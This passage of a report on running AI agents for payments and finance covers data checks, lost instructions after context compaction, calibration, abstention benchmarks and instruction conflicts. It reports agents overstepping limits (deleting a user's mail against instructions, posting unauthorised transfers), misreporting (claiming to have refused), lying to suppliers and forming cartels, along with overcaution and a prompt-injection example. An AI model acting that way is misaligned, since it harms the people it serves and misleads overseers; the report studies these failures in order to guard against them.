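| Timestamp | Code rejects any balance more than five minutes old | Old data with a new time on them |
| Cross-source comparison | The company's ledger must agree with the bank's records | A fault that affects both sources |
| Allowed values | Code accepts only the bank's own status codes and reporting periods | A valid code that answers the wrong question |

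A row count can reveal that a table was truncated only if it comes from a separate query or from the source system. If an interface cuts a table to 100 rows and then counts them, the count will be 100 and the check will pass. A timestamp should show when the balance was correct, not when the agent fetched it. Otherwise, a frozen feed can send the same balance every minute with a new time attached.

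Exact checks rarely raise false alarms. If the bank lists 200 payments and the agent has only 100, something is wrong, and the software can block the next step without human review. Comparisons between sources need more judgement, because a ledger and a bank account often differ for harmless reasons, such as a payment in transit. If the company allows a difference of $20,000 to avoid false alarms, a missing $16,750 will pass the check. Listing the payments in transit and subtracting them first allows a much smaller tolerance.

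There is little experimental evidence on how much these checks help AI agents. Mazumder and Lia recommend timestamp checks and comparisons between calls but did not test them. They did test automatic retries on their weakest agent, Llama 3.3. Retries raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10 but did not help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3, because a retry returns the same outdated figure.

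In the clearest measured success, Li and colleagues added the list of allowed values to the service's machine-readable description, and requests with a wrong value fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This doesn't help when a valid request returns only half the data. None of the fault-injection experiments above measured the effect of row counts or control totals, so the case for using them rests on arithmetic and their long use in accounting.

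The best place for these checks is between the tool and the agent. Kraishan likewise recommends validating a value when it enters the agent's context, instead of monitoring only for errors. If a check fails, the software can withhold the truncated table and return an explicit message that the data are unavailable. Agents handle visible failures like this better than silent ones. In the follow-up experiment at Carnegie Mellon, replacing misleading data with a refusal cut fabrication from 35.2% to 16.0%. Because agents still fabricated in about one run in six, the same software should also block any payment that depends on the missing data.

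## What happens when the agent's own memory or model degrades

An agent can get worse even when every tool returns correct data, because its working text has lost information or the model behind it has changed. Checks on incoming data don't catch these problems. For example, a payment agent might read the correct invoice and balance but still pay without approval, because the rule requiring approval has dropped out of its memory.

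| Change | What happens | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory fills up | Software removes older text | The agent repeats finished work or asks again for facts it had |
| A summary omits an instruction | The agent continues from the summary | Fluent work that breaks an old rule, with no error message |
| The model provider slows or fails | Replies arrive late, cut short or not at all | Delays and error codes, or nothing if only part of a reply is missing |
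| Software routes requests to a weaker model | Another model answers the same prompts | More mistakes at busy times, perhaps a different model name in the log |
| The provider updates the model | The same prompts lead to different choices | A sudden shift in how often the agent retries, refuses or asks for approval |

### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time, software sends it the instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far. This must all fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

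Suppose the payment agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and its instructions take up 2,000. If each invoice adds 4,000 tokens of documents, ledger entries and bank replies, the window overflows at the 50th invoice. The software then has to remove something. It may drop the oldest text, including a rule that the finance manager typed that morning, or clear old tool results. Many agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary written by a model.

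A summary can easily omit a rule that came up once and hasn't mattered since, such as "ask me before paying a new supplier". Each new summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule does not come back. At 238 payments a day, this agent would compact its memory roughly five times a day, or about 105 times in 21 working days. If, for illustration, each compaction had a 2% chance of losing the rule, the chance of losing it over those 21 days in one unbroken session would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁵, or about 88%.

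Removing text can also erase the record of a failed attempt. Woo and colleagues cite tests in which very small models repeated a failed call most often when they retried with no record of the first attempt. If the failed call was a payment that timed out, the agent might pay again, which is another reason for fixed code to hold the idempotency keys.

A company that tests its agent on 20 invoices will see none of this, because the window never fills.

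### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was the safety researcher mentioned earlier whose agent deleted her email without approval. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she killed the agent's processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

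Yue said that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. The timing fits, but the explanation rests on her account alone. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files beforehand. She said that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent's deletions.

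The agent later admitted that it had broken her rule and apologised. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can respond to an angry message with a confession regardless of what went wrong.

Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry mentions repeated stop commands, and these were new messages. Perhaps the agent was partway through a series of tool calls and would not read new messages until the series ended.

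Reports differ on how much Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes an academic who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Whatever the cause, the agent had permission to delete mail throughout, and its only instruction to wait was a sentence in a conversation. The agent said afterwards that it had saved the approval rule to its memory as a hard rule. A saved rule is harder to lose, but the model can still fail to follow it. A mail tool that blocked any deletion Yue hadn't confirmed would have worked even if the agent had forgotten every instruction.

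### Long runs in simulated and real shops

Agents can also go wrong over long periods for reasons other than a full memory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock from suppliers by email and set prices. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

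Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. Every model had runs that failed badly, often because it lost track of an order or acted as if a delivery had arrived before it did.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure by email and then tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily $2 fee. Every tool had worked properly, but the agent based each step on its earlier mistake, which remained in its history as if it were a fact.

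Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these breakdowns happened and when the context window filled up. With five runs per model, they could have missed a modest link, but the result suggests that a larger window would not be enough to prevent the breakdowns. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries but never read them back, so they could not help it.

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones do far better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the test, which covers a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a three-model competition in July 2026 with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the $2,218 from 2025, because the agents competed with one another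 under different rules. But an agent whose runs regularly collapsed after a few weeks would be unlikely to average so much.

A bank still couldn't leave the winning agent unsupervised. It broke 11 agreements with its competitors and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The final balance doesn't show this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending businesses, warns that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

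Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, also tried the idea with a real shop in Project Vend. The agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because mistakes built up and customers exploited its discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but the companies had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at once. The improvement can't be credited to the model alone, so a bank that upgrades only its model shouldn't expect the same gain.

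### An agent that goes quiet

An agent can also fail by doing nothing. In some stretches of the 2025 simulation, o3-mini waited for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers, while the daily fee reduced its cash.

Katie Paul of Reuters reported a similar problem in a consumer product on 8 September 2026, the day Meta released its Muse agent. A Meta employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. According to the employee's internal post, Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes turned off monitoring "for no apparent reason". Meta did not respond to questions about the incident.

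This is one person's account, and it doesn't identify the cause. The model might have dropped the task, or the software that triggers it might have failed. An expired login could also stop a page from refreshing. Meta's chief technology officer complained separately that Muse kept logging him out, but the report doesn't connect the two problems.

Muse works in the background on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, so users don't see it stop. A second Meta agent reviews Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission, but it can't catch an abandoned task because there is no planned action to review. If a bank's alert-triage agent stopped checking at 9:15, staff would see an empty list, just as they would on a quiet morning.

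Other employees had the opposite problem and received information that they didn't recognise. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that one employee said Muse had added two bank balances to a message about fishing weather, although he had never shared a bank account with it. Meta said that many such messages were fabrications that it had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether the data were invented or belonged to other customers. A bank would have an accuracy problem if the figures were invented and a data breach if they belonged to other customers, so its logs would need to record the source of each figure in the agent's memory.

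### Slow, substituted and updated models

Most companies use a model hosted by an outside provider, and if the provider slows down, the agent acts on older information. Suppose a trading agent reads a current price and sends it to the model, which usually answers in five seconds but now takes 90. The price is a minute and a half old when the order goes out, so code has to check the price's age again just before sending the order.

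During an outage, software may automatically switch an agent to another model, which keeps the agent running but can change how it handles payments. In *RetryBench*, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol always reused the valid idempotency key, while GPT-5.6 Luna often failed to. A company that tested its agent only with Sol and fell back to Luna would be relying on a model it had never tested, probably while many payments were timing out.

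The same model can perform differently through different providers. Aigazine reports that Andon Labs tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, on Vending-Bench through an outside provider and again through the developer's own service. The model did better through the developer's service and became the leading open model on the test. Some of the gap may be chance, because results vary widely between runs, but providers can also run the same model with different settings or at lower numerical precision.

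An update can have similar effects. The provider may replace the model behind a name the company's software already uses, or withdraw an old version and force the company to switch. Developers often adjust prompts and error messages to suit one model, and these changes may not work as well with another. Woo and colleagues found that the benefit of repositioning an error message varied across 13 open models. A newer model may also do worse on a particular job. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, though it gives little detail.

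Faulty hardware can also change a model without anyone updating it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates this by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers that determine a model's output. The weight stays damaged for the whole task, while the tools work normally. Retrying on the same machine would not help, because every call would use the damaged weight.

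### Faults in the model's replies

AgentChaos damages the model's replies on their way back to the agent, whereas the fault-injection experiments in the previous section mostly damaged what tools returned. It intercepts the web traffic between the model and the agent, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. The project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault settings, including server errors, timeouts, empty or garbled replies, and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls or on every call.

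The project tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows how many percentage points the share of solved problems fell on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The figures are averages over the fault settings.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder, a fixed sequence of stages | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD, a debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
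| AutoGen, a conversation between agents | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC, repeated rounds of revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

AgentChaos concludes that a system's design determines its robustness and that the systems rank the same with all four models, but its figures support only part of this. MapCoder did worst with every model, losing about twice as much as the others or more, probably because each of its stages depends on the one before. The order of the other three systems depends on the model. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other models.

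The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points. It worked on a different and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so the smaller loss is weak evidence that its design is better. If it solved few of those problems to begin with, its score could not have fallen much.

Truncated replies did more damage than crashes. Agents usually detected a server error or a timeout and tried again, but a reply that broke off early looked like valid output and passed to the next step. Suppose the model has to list 40 suppliers to pay, and its reply stops after the 12th. If the software accepts the list, the agent pays 12 suppliers and reports that it has finished. Code can catch this by comparing the list with the 40 invoices due that day.

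AgentChaos can also replay the model's previous reply, as a faulty cache might. If that reply contained a payment order, the agent would send the order again. Keeping one idempotency key per invoice would guard against this too.

Identifying the fault afterwards is hard. Truncation was the most harmful fault, but it was correctly diagnosed in only 4.3% of cases, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a separate project, gave models the records of failed runs and asked them to choose the fault from ten types. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 24.8% of the time, and smaller models 14% to 19%. A company should therefore log each raw reply, the name of the model that sent it and the provider's stated reason for the reply ending. Staff can then check the log for a substitution or cut-off instead of asking another model to infer it.

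### Rules, heartbeats and retests

An approval rule should exist outside the conversation, where no summary can remove it. The strongest safeguard is a payment tool that rejects any order above $25,000 without a valid approval. Some rules, such as "be careful with suppliers who are in dispute with us", are too vague for code to enforce. Software can store these in a file that the agent can't edit and add them to every model call.

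The software can also repeat the relevant rule just before each action, so that the rule is among the last things the model reads. At 5,000 payments a month, a 60-token reminder adds only 300,000 tokens. Reminders may work better as user messages than as system messages, which carry a developer's standing instructions. Woo and colleagues cite an engineering report that found this in early experiments with programming agents. An agent can still disobey a rule it has just been reminded of, so the payment tool's check has to remain.

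The same goes for facts about unfinished work. Before each payment, the agent should read from the company's ledger which invoices are paid, pending or disputed. Then it doesn't matter whether a summary recorded their status correctly.

To detect when an agent has stopped working, a company needs a heartbeat, a regular sign of activity that a separate program watches for. The heartbeat should track the agent's work, because a virtual machine can keep running after the agent has abandoned its task. If the triage agent is supposed to fetch new alerts every minute, the program can read the alert system's log and notify staff after three missed fetches. If an agent stopped after 15 minutes, as Muse reportedly did, staff would be notified about three minutes later. To check that the agent is also classifying the alerts it fetches, the company can add a harmless test alert every hour and notify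 staff if the agent doesn't classify it.

A failure like the one Yue experienced calls for hard limits and a kill switch. A heartbeat would not have helped, because the agent was busy the whole time.

Software can compare the model name in each reply with a list of tested versions. If the name isn't on the list, it can switch the agent to read-only mode until staff have tested the new version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to block a release automatically if the agent handles failures worse than before. The tests should include sessions long enough to trigger several compactions, because Yue's agent would have passed a shorter test.

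One run of the tests is not enough to judge an update. Woo and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, can vary by 2.2 to 6 points between runs, so a fall from 94% to 91% may be chance. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If an agent keeps the approval rule in each of 100 long sessions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

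The company may not know when a provider has changed something. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly, but an unannounced update the day after a test could go unnoticed for weeks. Running a short set of fixed cases every morning, before the agent receives permission to pay, would reveal a large change sooner.

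## When an agent is too uncertain to act

Even with working tools, a complete memory and a tested model, an agent may not know enough to act. The right alternative to guessing depends on what the agent doesn't know.

### Facts, goals and competence

When the payment agent is unsure of a fact, such as whether an account belongs to the supplier, it can usually look it up, but sometimes it has to wait. In FinalityBench, the simulation of a merchant's payment systems described earlier, Sharma included 45 pairs of cases that look identical in all four of the merchant's systems when the agent takes over. In each pair, the customer's payment later settles in one case and fails in the other. Neither payment has an outcome yet, so even the most authoritative query returns "unknown" for both, and the agent can't tell them apart by reasoning more.

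An agent may also be unsure of its goal. If a client tells a portfolio agent to "reduce exposure" to a share, the agent could sell some of the holding or hedge it with an option. It can't tell from market data which one the client meant, so it has to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete tasks, classifies gaps by whether they are in the goal, the context or the constraints, and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. "Reduce exposure" is an ambiguous goal. "Use the client's account" is ambiguous context if the client has two accounts, and an order to sell with no minimum price may be missing a constraint.

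Finally, an agent may know the facts and the goal but lack the skill for a task, such as reading handwritten invoices. Checking a database or asking the client won't fix that, so the work should go to a person or a better tool. This kind of uncertainty is probably the hardest for an agent to recognise, because the model that makes the error also has to judge how likely the error is.

### Confidence and the cost of a check

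An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the payments it calls 90% certain, 90% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total number of predictions, ȳ_b is the share of the group's predictions that were correct, and c̄_b is their average confidence. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 60, its ECE is 0.20.

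To choose which payments to check, a company needs an agent whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a property called discrimination. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without it, for example if it gets 95% of payments right and states 95% confidence in every one. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

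With both qualities, an agent could act selectively, going ahead only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose a payment is correct with probability p, a wrong payment loses L, and a reliable human check costs c. Acting without the check has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so it is better only when

(1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

If checking a $48,000 invoice costs $15, skipping the check is worthwhile only when p, the probability that the invoice is valid, exceeds 1 − 15/48,000, or about 99.97%. The payment agent already needs approval for payments above $25,000, so a company might make this calculation before raising that limit.

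If the agent states 99.97% but its true chance of being right is one percentage point lower, the expected loss is about $495, 33 times the cost of the check. Overstating confidence by ε adds εL to the expected loss, so the same calibration error costs more on larger payments.

| Loss if the payment is wrong | Confidence needed to skip a $15 check | Extra expected loss if confidence is one point too high |
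|---|---|---|
| $500 | 97.00% | $5 |
| $4,000 | 99.63% | $40 |
| $18,400 | 99.92% | $184 |
| $48,000 | 99.97% | $480 |

An agent that is always overconfident by one percentage point should never skip the check when more than $1,500 is at stake. Even when it claims to be 100% certain, it has a 1% chance of being wrong, so skipping the check on $1,500 carries an expected loss of $15.

Hardly any company could verify calibration this fine. To be 95% sure that more than 99.97% of payments made at this level of confidence are correct, a company would need to see about 9,600 of them without an error. At 50 payments of this size a month, that would take 16 years. Agents also tend to report confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and if they use whole numbers, only 100 passes the threshold.

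The formula leaves out the cost of delay and assumes the reviewer catches every error. If a check delays the payment and causes a $200 late fee, the threshold falls to 99.55%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the check is worth half as much and the threshold is 99.94%. Both thresholds are still far more precise than any agent's confidence in the experiments below.

### How well agents judge their own work

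*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on research tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which involve changing bookings and issuing refunds. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that its answer was correct.

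Newer models were generally better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The researchers also calculated how accurate the agents would have been if they had acted only on their most confident answers. Most models would have been modestly more accurate on GAIA. On τ-bench, most would have done no better than if they had picked tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have gained modestly. The τ-bench results are rough because they cover only 26 tasks, but τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, is closer to a bank's work than GAIA is.

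Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since a wrong answer key causes an agent that correctly claims success to be scored as overconfident. Errors in a bank's own records would cause the same problem. If its auditors misjudge one payment in 1,000, they can't establish whether an agent is right 99.97% of the time.

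Coding agents can be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review program changes written by the same model on 100 difficult tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73% when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. The predictions were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Confidence often fell during the work, but by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. A payment agent has an easier job and may judge itself better, but with gaps of at least 34 points here, it could do much better than these models and still be overconfident.

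*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose a reconciliation takes ten steps and the agent is right on each one 99% of the time, as it claims. The whole task succeeds 90% of the time if errors never occur together, and 99% of the time if they always do. In the paper's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long runs. A company should therefore measure confidence in the whole task at several points.

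Training can improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent's success rate did not fall. An ECE of 0.12 still means an average gap of 12 percentage points between stated confidence and actual success. The agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This ability could help a bank route difficult documents to staff, but it would be less useful for catching an occasional mistake on a routine invoice.

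### When agents should hold back

Even a poorly calibrated agent might stop when something is clearly wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed. In the other, the researchers changed one detail so that the agent should refuse or ask, for example by leaving out a required value or making two records disagree. An agent that always acted or always refused would fail every pair.

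Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The tasks came in pairs, with one version to do and one to decline, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Agents were better at noticing a missing or broken tool than missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. On average, they got both versions right in 61% of the tool pairs and 40% of the information pairs.

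In the cases where an agent should have held back, its behaviour fell into four groups.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without refusing or asking a question | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without raising the problem | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last group is small, but it shows why a company should check the ledger instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million by bank transfer when they should have abstained, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

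The agents were about as cautious when they could do damage as when they could not. They declined or asked in 63% of runs where the task would change something and 62% of runs where it only required a report. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool result. Those agents had a reason for doubt, unlike agents given the truncated tables described earlier.

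Newer models were not always better at abstaining. Abstention improved by 13 points across successive Claude models and by 22 points across successive Gemini models, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model and used a language model to judge the replies, so small differences between models are unreliable.

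### Asking a useful question

An uncertain agent can sometimes finish a task by asking a good question instead of refusing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents ask the right questions. The researchers took 300 tasks in programming and database analysis and made three to five essential details in each missing, vague or contradictory. The database tasks came from a collection that covers finance among other fields. In one, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counted as quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the details the researchers had altered.

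These are the results for the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
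| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions and filled gaps in the instructions with assumptions. Gemini found more of the gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. Everyday instructions would produce a smaller drop in success, because the researchers chose to leave out details that an agent could neither find nor guess, and an agent failed the task if it left even one gap unresolved.

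Having the agent ask all its questions at the start would not solve the problem, because most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the instructions. A portfolio agent may likewise discover only after opening the client's records that "the bond fund" could mean either of two funds. It should therefore read the records first and ask before it trades.

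Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for finding gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions. It improved at both and completed more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped with the other. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. With other methods, agents that asked about equally often differed considerably in how many decisions they got right, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement.

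*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models also differ widely in how they ask questions, based on tests with 285 incomplete versions of long tasks from *LHAW* (2026). *LHAW* also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be. A bank that changes models should therefore expect the number of questions to change, even if its instructions stay the same.

### Where to get the signal

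A company could compare repeated attempts, train a separate predictor or use fixed rules, rather than rely only on the agent's stated confidence.

| Signal | Evidence of accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the work and states its confidence | AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 on coding tasks | $0.23 per review |
| The model looks for faults first, then states its confidence | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64 on the same tasks | $0.52 per review |
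| Agreement over repeated attempts | Errors can be shared, so agreement can mislead | About five times the usual cost for five attempts |
| A separate predictor trained on past runs | Better calibration and discrimination in early tests | Many runs with known outcomes, then little per case |
| A fixed rule on missing or mismatched fields | Exact for the gaps it covers, blind to others | Close to nothing |

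In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, prompting models to look for faults reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. This cost an extra 29 cents, which is little compared with $15 for a human check, so the obstacle is accuracy rather than cost. The prompt lowered GPT's confidence by similar amounts for sound and faulty work. It lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence more for faulty work, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

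Asking an agent to state its confidence at every step may also distract it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the uncertainty prompts became more elaborate. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident with every method on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

With repeated attempts, the agent might read an invoice five times and call for help if one reading gives a different account number. It should repeat only the reading and send the payment once. Repeated readings measure directly how stable the agent's answer is, while asking the agent gives only its own estimate. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent estimated how often a repeat of a data analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the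 results of actual repeats, and 0.18 when the data contained no real effect.

But attempts can agree and still be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues asked three different models to predict whether coding tasks would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Similarly, an agent that read a forged invoice five times would get the same fraudulent account number each time.

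*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate predictor on runs whose outcome is known, using features of the whole run, such as how the model's confidence changes between steps. It reports gains in calibration and discrimination, including on new types of task, but notes that labelled runs are expensive to collect. A simpler predictor can adjust the agent's stated confidence to match past results. This reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUROC would still be 0.58. Most of the adjusted scores would be near the agent's 35% average, so they would be of little help in choosing what to review.

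Fixed rules avoid the calibration problem because they don't estimate a probability. Software with a rule to stop payment when an invoice has no account number will do so every time. The best model in AgentAbstain got only 69.4% of pairs right when one version in the pair was missing a required value.

Sharma's simulation also shows how consistent a fixed rule can be. The simple program described earlier, which waits for a final outcome, was exactly right on the same 85.4% of the full set of tasks in all five runs, even though each run had different message faults. A program that relied on ordinary status updates was right on 54.0% of tasks in a single run but on only 17.4% in all five, because its success depended on which messages arrived.

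A rule that checks for missing fields won't detect that "reduce exposure" is ambiguous, because the instruction field is filled in. The company can fix this by having the client choose "sell" or "hedge" on a form, so that the rule detects a blank field if the client doesn't choose. On this evidence, the company should use fixed rules to trigger handovers wherever it can write them, and treat the agent's own doubts as an additional trigger.

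### Agents that escalate everything

An agent that escalates every case is useless, however safe it is. At $15 a check, reviewing all 5,000 monthly payments would cost $75,000, and tired reviewers would miss many of the errors. Sharma found that models can be too cautious with money. They took an irreversible step too early in only 0.4% of cases, and in the paired cases they tended to lose money by giving up sales that customers would have paid for.

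Results from AgentAbstain give a rough estimate of the trade-off. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 79.0% of the tasks it should have declined and completed 76.5% of those it should have completed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 65.4% and 90.5%. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 payments are wrong, and a person checks every good payment the agent fails to complete, at $15 each. At these rates, Claude would stop about seven more wrong payments than Gemini and send about 690 more good ones to a person. Each additional wrong payment stopped would cost about $1,500 in checks, which is worthwhile if a typical error loses $4,000 but not if it loses $500. Some of the failures to complete good tasks were probably mistakes rather than caution, so the actual cost could be lower or higher.

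A company can avoid much of this by setting the limit from the agent's measured error rate instead of its confidence in each payment. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the largest loss at which the agent should act without a check:

L = c / (1 − p)

If checking a payment costs $15 and the error rate is 1%, the limit is $1,500. If fixed rules cut the error rate to 0.1%, the limit rises to $15,000. The payment agent's $25,000 limit is justified only if the agent makes fewer than six errors in 10,000 payments. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need to see about 5,000 payments in a row without an error, or one month's work. It should calculate separate limits for groups such as new suppliers, where errors are likely to be more common.

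The measured error rate, unlike the agent's confidence, reflects errors the agent did not suspect at the time, such as those caused by truncated tables or fake news headlines. But the company has to find those errors afterwards, or it will set the limit too high.

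## Which instruction an agent follows when instructions conflict

When instructions conflict, somebody must have decided beforehand which one counts, and the agent or the software around it has to apply that decision.

### Four kinds of conflict

People with different authority may give an agent opposite orders. For example, a clerk may tell a payment agent to hold an invoice while the finance director tells it to pay. The company has to specify which decisions each person may make, because seniority alone doesn't settle such conflicts. A director may outrank the clerk and still have no power to waive a sanctions check.

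A new order may contradict a standing rule. Suppose the finance manager tells the agent in the morning not to pay Harlow, a supplier, until a dispute is over, and in the afternoon tells it to pay everything due that day. She may have settled the dispute or forgotten about it. The later order is usually the better guide to what someone wants, but companies write standing rules partly to protect themselves from hasty orders. If the agent no longer has the morning message in its memory, it won't notice the conflict.

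An agent's goal may conflict with a limit. If the payment agent has to pay $48,000 today and no approver is available, it could send two payments of $24,000, each just below its approval threshold. That would achieve the goal and comply with the wording of the limit but defeat its purpose.

Some text only looks like an instruction. For example, an invoice may contain the sentence "Please update our bank details before paying". When someone plants such text to steer an agent, security researchers call it prompt injection. Honest suppliers write the same sentence, so the agent should treat it as a claim that somebody needs to check rather than assume every instance is an attack.

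### A $48,000 invoice

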